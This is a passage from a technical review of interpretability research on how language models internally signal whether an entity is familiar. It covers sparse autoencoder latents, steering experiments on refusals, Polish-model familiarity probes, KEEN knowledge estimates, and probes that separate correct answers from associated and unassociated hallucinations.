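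Even accurate counts would not solve the problem of shared names. Rohweder and colleagues examined which words OLMo 3 was disposed to output about Rolf Thommessen, whom their dataset lists as an actor. The top result was the beginning of "whistleblowing", probably because the law firm Thommessen is known for its work in that area. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top results included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. If the hidden state at the last name token largely reflects a more prominent namesake, the actor's correct count would be the wrong label for training a probe on that vector.

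## Signals that mark a name as familiar, and experiments that alter them

Srinivas and colleagues trained probes that could tell real names from invented ones, but a probe's score does not show whether the difference affects the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change the signal and see how the model's answers change. They call this signal familiarity, meaning an internal difference between entities that the model recognises and those it doesn't. Most of the experiments count refusals, because declining to answer is the sensible response to a question about an unfamiliar name.

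### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers, and repeated the work on the 9B version and on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. From a hidden state x, the autoencoder computes

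a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

Each entry of a is a latent. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Every other latent gives the amount of one direction, a row of W_dec, in the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero latents)

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct x accurately while using few directions at a time. Individual latents often match a recognisable topic. One latent in an earlier Gemma model is active on news text about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

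Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore measure the model's recall, not how often a name occurred in its training text. Some labels will be wrong, because a model may guess a city's country from its name, or may have learned about an entity but not the particular facts in Wikidata.

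They then compared which latents were active at the last name token. The separation score of a latent is

s = f_known − f_unknown

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the latent is active. A latent that is active on 80 percent of known entities and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.75. For latents that mark unknown entities, the subtraction is the other way round. The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. This fits the finding of Geva and colleagues that early MLPs gradually add attributes of the entity at this position.

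To find latents that work across entity types, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each latent by its score on the entity type where it did worst, and excluded any active on more than 2 percent of random tokens. They selected a known-entity latent at layer 13, which is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-entity latent at layer 15, which is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Word frequency alone can't explain the difference, since "20 Angry Men" consists of common words. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested both latents on 800 held-out entities and found AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent.

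Another test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53 percent of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6 percent. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 76 and 13 percent. The unknown-entity latent was active more often in both models, as expected, but it missed many songs that the models can't have known, perhaps partly because new songs reuse old titles.

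Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the predictability of a token does not explain the latents' responses. It was a possible explanation because the last token of a famous name is usually easy to guess from the ones before it. On web text, the correlation in Gemma 2 2B between a latent's value and the probability that the model had given the token was 0.07 for the known-entity latent and 0.00 for the other.

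The figure of 0.07 is less reassuring than it looks, because the latent is active on only 0.6 percent of tokens. If a latent is simply on for a share q of tokens, and those tokens are D standard deviations more predictable than the others, the correlation is

r = D √(q(1 − q))

With q = 0.006 and D = 1, r is 0.08, so a correlation of 0.07 could mean that the latent's tokens are almost one standard deviation more predictable than other tokens. But for the known-entity latent in Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so predictability is unlikely to be the general explanation.

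### From an unfamiliar name to a refusal

Ferrando and colleagues found these latents in the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. They then tested their effects in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. The method, steering, adds a multiple of the latent's direction d to the hidden state while the model runs:

x_new = x + α d

The researchers added these directions at the last name token and at the tokens that close the user's turn. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100 percent for all four entity types. With this direction added, the model even declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously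 declined to discuss. In Llama 3.1, the known-entity direction did not lower refusals at all.

Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction by changing every matrix W that writes to the hidden states:

W_new = W − W d dᵀ

If d has length 1, the outputs of these matrices now have no component along d. Refusals dropped sharply. This is better evidence that the chat model relies on the direction, because removing it doesn't push hidden states to extreme values. However, removing it at every layer and position may also disturb other computations.

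The unknown-entity direction also interferes with the recall of facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in the upper layers copy attributes from the last name token to the final position. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, a head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and a head in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". These heads attend more to the name when the entity is known. The strength of this attention depends partly on the key, a vector that each head computes from the hidden state at the name, so changing that hidden state can affect what the head retrieves.

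Steering confirmed this. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a name reduced attention to that name, even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The unknown-entity direction lowered average attention significantly more than nine of ten random latents in Gemma 2 2B, and more than all ten in Llama 3.1. In Gemma 2 9B, its effect was significantly larger than that of only one random latent, though the second-best latent for unknown entities had a significantly larger effect than nine.

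The same direction thus makes the model more likely to refuse and less able to retrieve an answer. The experiments don't show whether the second effect causes the first. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, steering shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" as expected. The shift was small for unknown entities, where the model leaned towards "Yes" anyway.

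### Values the model reaches by itself

The steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they changed. At that strength, steering along a direction could cause refusals through parts of the model that normal variation in the latent never affects. Che and Li therefore tested the same two latents at values that occur without steering.

A replication on 400 questions about unknown entities reproduced the original effect. Strongly steering the unknown-entity latent at the name and all later tokens raised from 33 to 79 percent the share of answers in which the chat version of Gemma 2 2B admitted ignorance or declined. Changing the latent only at the last name token had a smaller effect. A value near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the extreme value that steering produces raised it by 12 points. Most of the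 original effect therefore probably comes from changing the tokens after the name.

Che and Li also swapped values between 148 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown entity. The model declined 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. They measured how much of this gap a swap moves:

share moved = (change in the refusal rate after the swap) / (natural gap)

Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from the unknown question into the known one closed 12 percent of the gap, or about 3 points, and the reverse swap closed 7 percent. The same two swaps for the known-entity latent closed 5 and 20 percent. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero. There were too few pairs to rule out modest effects, but neither latent seems to account for most of the model's normal refusals.

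Another experiment used two names for the same entity, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. The chat model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one, and the known-entity latent was more active. Copying the complete hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the latent's value recovered none. The information the model needs to answer is therefore in the hidden state at the name, but not in this latent.

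A latent is only one direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, so Che and Li also tested the difference between the average hidden states of known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from an unknown entity to a known one produced 89 percent of the natural gap in refusals, but the reverse swap removed only 7 percent. The direction can trigger refusals at normal strength, but the model refuses almost as often without it, perhaps because other components carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B the pattern was reversed, with the first swap producing 27 percent of the gap and the second removing 61 percent. An experiment that only adds or only removes a direction can therefore miss much of its role.

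Steering along a direction that separates known from unknown names also doesn't always work. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 on. But adding the average difference between the groups, which should have made the model more cautious, made it invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues found that this difference partly reflected the wording of the prompts.

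They also took a latent that was active on 88 percent of the invented names and none of the real ones and amplified it by up to 50 times, but this did not change how often the model refused. This may have failed where Ferrando and colleagues succeeded because the latent is in layer 22, after the attention heads in layers 18 and 20 have already retrieved the attributes.

The perfect probe score is weak evidence about entity frequency, because the invented names already differed from the real ones at layer 0, before the model had done any computation. The length of the name's input embedding alone classified 83 percent of the entities correctly. In a more informative comparison that used only real entities, a single attention head in layer 9 separated obscure entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.99, which suggests that familiarity comes in degrees.

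### Famous, obscure and invented names in Polish

Two studies by Grzegorz Brzezinka examine this with Polish entities. The first, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), tests four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The names come from four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), each with 42 famous entities, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. The footballer Robert Lewandowski is among the famous athletes, and an invented one might have a name like "Roman Lewandowicz". Brzezinka gave each model the Polish equivalent of "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence." and recorded its internal state at the last token of the prompt, before it generated anything.

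The idea was that recalling a fact might concentrate activity in a few neurons, while guessing might spread it out. For neurons with activations z_i in one MLP layer, Brzezinka computed

p_i = z_i² / Σ z_j²

IPR = Σ p_i²

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons dominate, and the entropy S is high when activity is spread out. If four neurons all have an activation of 1, each p_i is 0.25 and the IPR is 0.25. If the first neuron's activation is 3 instead, its p_i is 0.75 and the IPR rises to 0.58. Unlike a probe, these measures need no training, though Brzezinka used the labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two measures. The table gives the range of AUROCs for athletes across the four models. Its last row covers only comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side.

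| Comparison | Better of IPR and entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous or invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous or obscure | 0.97–1.00 | above 0.99 |
| Obscure or invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Famous athletes: right or wrong answers | 0.68–0.78 | 0.58–0.93 |

For famous against invented names, the untrained measures reached 0.95 to 1.00 across all four groups. Brzezinka chose the best of dozens of layers and reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, both of which inflate the scores. With random labels, the same procedure produced scores of up to about 0.7. The first two rows are far above that level, and when Brzezinka picked the layer on half of the athletes and tested it on the other half, the score for famous against invented names was still 0.93 to 0.97. Because the reported score is the same whichever group had the higher value, it does not by itself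 confirm that familiar names concentrate activity.

The models distinguish famous names from obscure ones at least as well as they distinguish famous names from invented ones, but they have more trouble telling obscure names from invented ones. The signal therefore reflects how well known an entity is much more than whether it exists, as we would expect if it depends on exposure in training.

The familiarity signal has a much weaker link to factual reliability. Brzezinka had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 grade five answers about each famous athlete. The smallest model got all five right for none of the 42 athletes, while the three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. A more lenient rubric, which tolerated omissions and cut-off answers, raised the numbers to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Yet familiarity was almost perfectly readable in all four models, even the smallest. Small models often identified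 a famous athlete correctly and then added an invented title.

Within the famous group, neither the probe nor the untrained measures consistently separated right from wrong answers. The probe's best score, 0.93 for the largest model, depends on just nine athletes with at least one wrong answer. In the most evenly balanced comparison, the probe scored 0.58. With only 42 athletes, scores around 0.7 can easily arise by chance.

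Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy predicts correctness better than the internal measures do. This method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. It scored 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But that test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, about whom the models were almost certain to be wrong. The internal measures were tested only on famous athletes, where errors are harder to detect, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

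A probe trained on one group of entities usually worked on the others, with average AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. The large failures all involved cities, where the prompt began with "What is" instead of "Who is". In the 7B model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. When Brzezinka used the same wording for writers and cities, probes trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities in every model, though probes trained on cities still worked less well on writers. Signals at the last token of a prompt can therefore depend on the wording as well as the name.

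### Familiarity by degree

Separating famous names from invented ones is so easy that even the smallest model reaches the ceiling. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka's second study, uses a finer scale. It includes 1,440 Polish entities, again in four groups, each with 300 real entities (30 from each tenth of the popularity range on Polish Wikipedia) and 60 invented ones. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate entities in the three most popular tenths from invented names, then tested how closely its scores followed page views among all the real entities. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over the four groups, along with those for two base models.

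| Model | Polish training | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | yes | 0.35 |
| Bielik 4.5B | yes | 0.43 |
| Bielik 7B | yes | 0.44 |
| Bielik 11B | yes | 0.57 |
| PLLuM 4B | yes | 0.29 |
| PLLuM 8B | yes | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base of PLLuM 8B) | no special focus | 0.19 |
| PLLuM 12B | yes | 0.28 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B (base of PLLuM 12B) | no special focus | 0.10 |
| Gemma-4 E4B and 12B | no special focus | 0.09 and 0.09 |
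| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 14B | no special focus | 0.08, 0.00 and 0.11 |

The correlations are 0.28 to 0.57 in the models adapted to Polish and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Size can't explain this, since the smallest Bielik model has a far higher correlation than Qwen3 14B.

The most informative rows are for PLLuM, a family of models made by continuing to train existing models on Polish text. With the same architecture and tokenizer, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in one case and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other. This is the closest either study comes to changing how often a model has encountered the entities. However, the extra training also improved the models' Polish in general, and part of the rise could come from the PLLuM developers' own instruction tuning.

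With only four families, many other differences between them could contribute to the gap. The low correlations for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may also be due more to the probe than to the models. The probe was trained on popular and invented names, so it may have learned to detect invented names instead of degrees of fame. In the first study, a probe trained to separate famous from obscure entities in Gemma-4 12B reached an average AUROC of 0.94, so that model does contain some information about popularity. A regression trained directly on page views might recover more of it.

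A pilot for the second study reported a much higher average correlation with page views, 0.75. It used the first study's famous and obscure entities, which form two separate groups of equal size. As calculated earlier, telling two such groups apart gives an expected correlation of 0.75 even if the order within each group is random. The pilot also found a correlation among the famous entities alone, so its signal reflected more than the difference between the groups, but the figures for the full popularity range are more trustworthy.

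Accuracy also rises with page views, at least in the largest Bielik model, from 6 percent for the least popular tenth to 68 percent for the most popular. Qwen3 14B reached only 16 percent for the most popular tenth. Popularity could raise both accuracy and the probe's score, so their rising together doesn't show that one affects the other.

The signal does not depend much on the language of the question. Using the first study's entities, Brzezinka replaced the Polish "Kim jest" with "Who is", left the names unchanged and tested probes trained in one language on the other. The probes kept 96 to 101 percent of their AUROC for distinguishing famous names from invented ones. When the test entities were also new to the probes, those for the Bielik models kept at least 98 percent, but those for the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74 to 93 percent, probably because they had relied partly on the particular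 names in the training set.

### Steering refusals in Gemma-4

Gemma-4 12B is the only model in these experiments that refused often enough to test whether familiarity affects refusals. Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction d at layer 30 by subtracting the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, and scaled it to length 1. While the model generated its answer, the experiment changed the hidden state at every position:

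h_new = h + α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d

Here 3840 is the number of dimensions. A negative α makes an entity look less familiar. At α = −24, the length of the added vector is 24/√3840, or about 39 percent, of the hidden state's length, and at α = 8 it is about 13 percent. These changes are much smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues made, but Brzezinka did not check whether the resulting values occur naturally.

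Without steering, the model refused to answer for about 24 percent of the famous athletes. At α = −24, it refused for all of them. For obscure and invented athletes, refusals fell from 73 percent to zero at α = 8, and the model produced fluent invented biographies instead. Intermediate steering strengths gave intermediate refusal rates, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of one setting.

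As a control, Brzezinka added three random directions of the same length. They never produced a refusal in Polish, but at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they turned every answer into gibberish, repetition or text in another language. The control shows that the familiarity direction is unusual in leaving the text readable. It can't show that only familiarity affects refusals, because a model producing gibberish can't refuse properly. A direction with another clear meaning, such as the difference between athletes and musicians, would be a more demanding control.

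The sample is also small. With 42 athletes per condition, the 95 percent interval for the unsteered refusal rate on famous athletes runs from 14 to 39 percent. Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes used to test it, although a direction computed from some of them separated the others just as well (an AUROC of 0.80 in both cases). A bigger limitation is that the experiment steered every position, including those of the answer, so the direction might work by making the model's own words sound less certain as it writes them. To show that the familiarity of the name leads to the refusal, an experiment would have to steer only the prompt positions, ideally with values from real prompts, as in Che and Li's tests.

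Some evidence suggests that the model normally uses such a signal. The model refused in every sample to discuss seven of the famous athletes, and familiarity measured before the answer identified these seven with an AUROC of 0.96. Among obscure and invented athletes, however, this familiarity measure barely predicted which the model would refuse to discuss, while late layers predicted this with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

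Brzezinka therefore computed a separate refusal direction at layer 44, which was nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14). Subtracting it halved refusals for obscure and invented athletes, to 36 percent, but adding it had little effect. So a familiarity signal in the middle layers may feed into a later decision about whether to answer, but the experiments don't trace that connection.

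### Models that never refuse

Whether a model refuses or hedges when a name is unfamiliar depends heavily on how its developers trained it to respond. In the first study, the four Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. Two answers were refusals and one was hedged. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged admissions of ignorance. But with the same prompt, Gemma-4 12B refused in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

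The second study tested the largest model of each family on 320 entities, collecting five answers per entity. Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B each gave 1,600 answers without refusing once. Yet in all three, probes separated real from invented names well, and better than a classifier that saw only the characters of the name. A model can evidently contain a familiarity signal that does not make it refuse. The signal might still affect answers in other ways, such as making them vaguer, but Brzezinka did not measure this.

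*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among the models it tested. Some often replied that they didn't know an entity, while others always gave a confident biography.

Even Gemma-4 12B's refusals depend on more than whether a name is familiar. It declined 52 to 64 percent of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3 percent of the time for real cities. Its developers may have trained it to be especially cautious about people. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises an entity, and a high one may reflect the type of question more than the name.

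### Frequency or something that goes with it

These experiments show that some directions that separate well-known from little-known entities can change how often a model refuses. They do not show that the model computes entity frequency, because neither study counted mentions in training text. Ferrando and colleagues defined known entities by the facts the model could recall, and Brzezinka used page views.

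Steering can't close this gap, because a direction built from such groups mixes everything that differs between them. Suppose that hidden states record entity frequency along a direction u and the amount of recallable information along another direction v. Famous entities have more of both, so the difference between the group averages is roughly

d = c₁ u + c₂ v

with positive c₁ and c₂. Adding d raises both. If refusals depend only on v, steering along d will still work, and it would work equally well if the model did not represent frequency at all and c₁ were zero.

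To separate exposure from recall, researchers need entities that are high on one and low on the other. For example, a company that appears only in thousands of sponsor lists would be frequent in the training text, but Ferrando and colleagues' labeling method would probably class it as unknown. If the known-entity latent were active on many such names, it would be tracking exposure more than recall. If the unknown-entity latent were active instead, recall would be the better explanation. The experiment requires a model whose training text researchers can search, which rules out Gemma.

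## Probes for how much a model knows about an entity, and the errors they miss

The experiments on familiarity divided entities into groups such as known and unknown, but a model may know a footballer's club and nationality without knowing his birthplace. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a model knows about an entity. This estimate is more useful to a retrieval system than the entity's frequency.

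### How KEEN scores an entity

For an entity such as Napoleon, KEEN works in four steps:

1. The model processes the text "This document describes Napoleon". The opening words keep the name out of the first position, where hidden states are often distorted.
2. At the last name token, the researchers save the hidden states of three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up the model, which work better than the earliest layers. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 23 to 25.
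3. They rescale each dimension so that its values across all the entities run from 0 to 1, then average the three vectors into one vector z.
4. The probe computes a score, f(z) = σ(θ · z), where θ contains one learned weight per dimension.

The probe learns to predict the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly:

y = correct answers / questions asked

Pythia 12B answered two thirds of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so his target score y is 0.67. Training minimises the squared error between the target and the probe's prediction, (y − f(z))², over all training entities. When Gottesman and Geva left out σ, the probe's predictions clustered narrowly around 0.5.

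The KEEN paper took 3,472 entities from PopQA and extended the dataset's 16 relations to 42, which gave an average of 5.3 questions per entity. The table shows the correlation between KEEN's scores and accuracy on 694 entities held out of its training. The middle row is for the same kind of probe trained on the output of the last attention layer.

| Predictor | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
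|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Probe on attention output | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| KEEN | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

KEEN explains 34 to 46 percent of the variance in accuracy, compared with 6 to 10 percent for page views. Even a perfect probe would explain well under 100 percent, because accuracy is measured on only five questions per entity. If a model could answer half of all questions about an entity, its accuracy on five of them would have a standard error of 22 percentage points.

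The scores also fall as a model hedges on a larger share of questions. This is consistent with evidence that an internal familiarity signal can affect refusals, but it is only a correlation.

### Why page views do so much worse

Hidden states, as read by KEEN, predict a model's knowledge of an entity better than page views do. But page views are a noisy proxy for the model's exposure to the entity, so KEEN could do better just by reading exposure more accurately. Its advantage therefore doesn't show that hidden states contain anything beyond a record of exposure.

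The comparison is also uneven, because Gottesman and Geva trained KEEN on about 2,200 labelled entities but used raw page views. Page views are extremely skewed, so an ordinary correlation with them depends heavily on a few very famous entities. Taking the logarithm reduces this problem. In a second task, predicting the share of true claims in a generated biography, raw page views correlated at 0.37 with the results for Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA. A log-based version reached 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. Gottesman and Geva report that KEEN still did better in every other case, but they don't give those figures. The p-values for Vicuna imply that the biography test set contained only about 40 people, too few to distinguish 0.65 from 0.66.

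KEEN can also use an entity's type, which page views do not contain. One variant first converts the hidden states into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, and the tokens with large positive weights include "Senator", "Players" and "Movie". Pythia 12B answered 35 percent of questions correctly for the average entity, but 54 to 67 percent for four example entities that scored highly on "Senator". Accuracy may differ partly because entities of different types, such as politicians and films, get different questions, and some questions are easier than others.

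A fairer baseline would be a regression on entity type and the logarithm of the entity's actual count in the training text. Researchers could run this comparison on the Pythia models, whose training text is public. If KEEN still did much better, the hidden states it reads would have to contain information about the model's knowledge that frequency and type don't supply.

### Knowledge that a model no longer uses

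Gottesman and Geva also tested whether the KEEN score changes when a model learns about an entity. For each of 20 entities, they fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity and applied the probe they had trained on the original model. On average, accuracy on the target entities rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. Fine-tuning increased both exposure and knowledge, so this result doesn't show which of the two the probe measures.

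The same training made the model worse at answering questions about other entities, but those entities' KEEN scores barely changed. For a copy fine-tuned on the biochemist Adil Shamoo, Gottesman and Geva selected 85 entities on which the model's accuracy had fallen but whose scores had not. Average accuracy on these entities fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while their average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

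To test whether the information was still there, they used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one place in a model to another. They copied the hidden states at the entity's name from layers 20 to 23 of the fine-tuned model into layer 30, close to the end, so that the layers in between could not alter them. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost back to its original level. Inserting the hidden states from all positions into layer 30 of the original model raised accuracy by 0.27. The fine-tuned model evidently still encoded much of the information, but its later layers kept it out of the answers.

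The recovery is probably exaggerated. A patched answer counted as correct if any of the four source layers produced it, while the unpatched models had only one attempt. For an entity called "Recovery", the original model answered 17 percent of the questions correctly, and the fine-tuned model answered none correctly. The two kinds of patching reached 50 and 67 percent, far above the original. Patching the original model the same way would show how much the extra attempts help.

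A score of 0.49 predicts twice the accuracy that the fine-tuned model achieved on these 85 entities. Whatever the cause of this mismatch, a retrieval system using the old probe would skip many searches it needs.

### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge about an entity, which it can do and still be wrong. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which may help a model say correctly that he studied there or lead it to say wrongly that he was born there.

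They sort answers into three categories:

- Factual associations are correct answers.
- Associated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend strongly on the entity's name.
- Unassociated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend on it only weakly, such as a guess that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues block attention from the later tokens to the name and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If P is the distribution before blocking and Q the one after it, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

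JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. JS is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and at most log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" for Obama from 0.8 to 0.2, and that of "Portland" for Johnston from 0.30 to 0.25, with all the remaining probability on one other city. The JS divergences are 0.19 and 0.002. The threshold is the average JS divergence among correct answers. If that were 0.1, the answer about Obama would be an associated error and the one about Johnston an unassociated error.

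The experiment used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral 7B gave similar proportions of each.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B. The detector in the first row uses the hidden states of three consecutive layers at the last token of the name, as KEEN does.

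| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the last name token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the final position to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the final position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five signals detect unassociated errors well, but even the best is only moderately useful for associated ones. At a cut-off of 0.5, a detector on the final position caught 60 percent of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32 percent of correct answers. Sampling several answers and checking their consistency gave the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Page views detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the KEEN-style detector when measured by AUROC, which depends only on rank and so is unaffected by skew. This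 adds to the suspicion that the correlations in Gottesman and Geva's comparison understate how useful page views are.

The two kinds of error also occur for different entities. For people in the lowest of three popularity bins, 5 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 1 percent were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. In the highest bin, the shares were 52, 14 and 34 percent. The proportion of errors that these signals tend to miss is therefore

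- for the least popular people: 1 / (1 + 94) ≈ 1 percent
- for the most popular people: 14 / (14 + 34) ≈ 29 percent

Even a filter that removed every unassociated error, and nothing else, would leave many wrong answers about famous people. It would keep 66 percent of the answers in the top bin, and about one in five of those would be wrong (14 percent of all answers in the bin). Users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, so associated errors may be more common in practice than in a dataset with many obscure names.

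The length of the hidden states shows the same overlap. Cheang and colleagues averaged vector length over the tokens of each name. The average for associated errors was close to that for correct answers at every layer. For unassociated errors it was smaller at nearly every layer, by about 5 percent in layers 10 to 15. They attribute the difference to frequency, citing earlier evidence that entities seen more often in training produce longer vectors. This is plausible, but as with the familiarity directions, the difference could also come from how much the model knows about these people. Either way, vector length is a poor guide to whether an answer about a famous person is true.

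### Teaching a model to refuse

If a model can't distinguish associated errors from correct answers internally, it should also be hard to train it to refuse only when it would be wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the fine-tuned model refused 82 percent of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5 percent of those it had originally answered correctly. It was thus no more likely to refuse when it would have made an associated error than when it would have been right.

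When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind and 23.5 percent of the unassociated kind. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how varied the hidden states are. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between the final-position vectors was about 0.5 among unassociated errors, but only about 0.2 among associated errors and among correct answers. Unassociated errors share a pattern that a model can learn to recognise, probably because their vectors contain little about the person and much about the wording of the question.

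### How strong the objection is

Some of the overlap between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting method. It classes an error as associated only if the model relies on the name about as much as it does for correct answers, so other measures of that reliance will look similar too. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, and they found similar patterns when they altered hidden states directly. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average, so many correct answers probably fall below it and would count as depending only weakly on the name by the same test. The two kinds of error are better understood as the ends of a scale.

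A model's answer can depend strongly on a person's name even if the model has learned nothing about that person. For example, a model might guess a Japanese first name for the father of someone with a Japanese surname, and blocking the name would change that guess considerably. But such guesses probably explain few of the cases, because they should be at least as common for obscure people, for whom associated errors hardly occur.

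Hidden states retain some information about associated errors. The two hidden-state detectors scored 0.65 and 0.69 for Llama 3, while page views did no better than guessing. The researchers placed the name after the relation, as in "The name of the father of [subject] is", so the hidden state at the name could reflect what the model has learned about that person's father. KEEN rules this out by using a neutral prompt.

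Another defense of KEEN is that it is meant to measure knowledge. In this dataset, 84 percent of Llama's errors were unassociated, which are the errors a system should prevent by looking things up. This defense works for obscure entities, but much less well for famous ones.

Gottesman and Geva state that KEEN's main limitation is that it scores entities rather than individual facts. It may estimate that a model will answer 55 percent of questions about Napoleon correctly, but the score doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. A system that relies on the score has to search either for every question about Napoleon or for none. For the same reason, KEEN can't distinguish a true statement about Obama and Chicago from a false one.

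### Predicting whether one answer will be right

Other probes use the hidden state at the end of the question, so their scores can differ between two questions about the same entity. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built such a probe by subtracting the average hidden state for questions a model gets wrong from the average for those it gets right:

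w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They trained this direction on TriviaQA in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested it on other questions without retraining. As a rival, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

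| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
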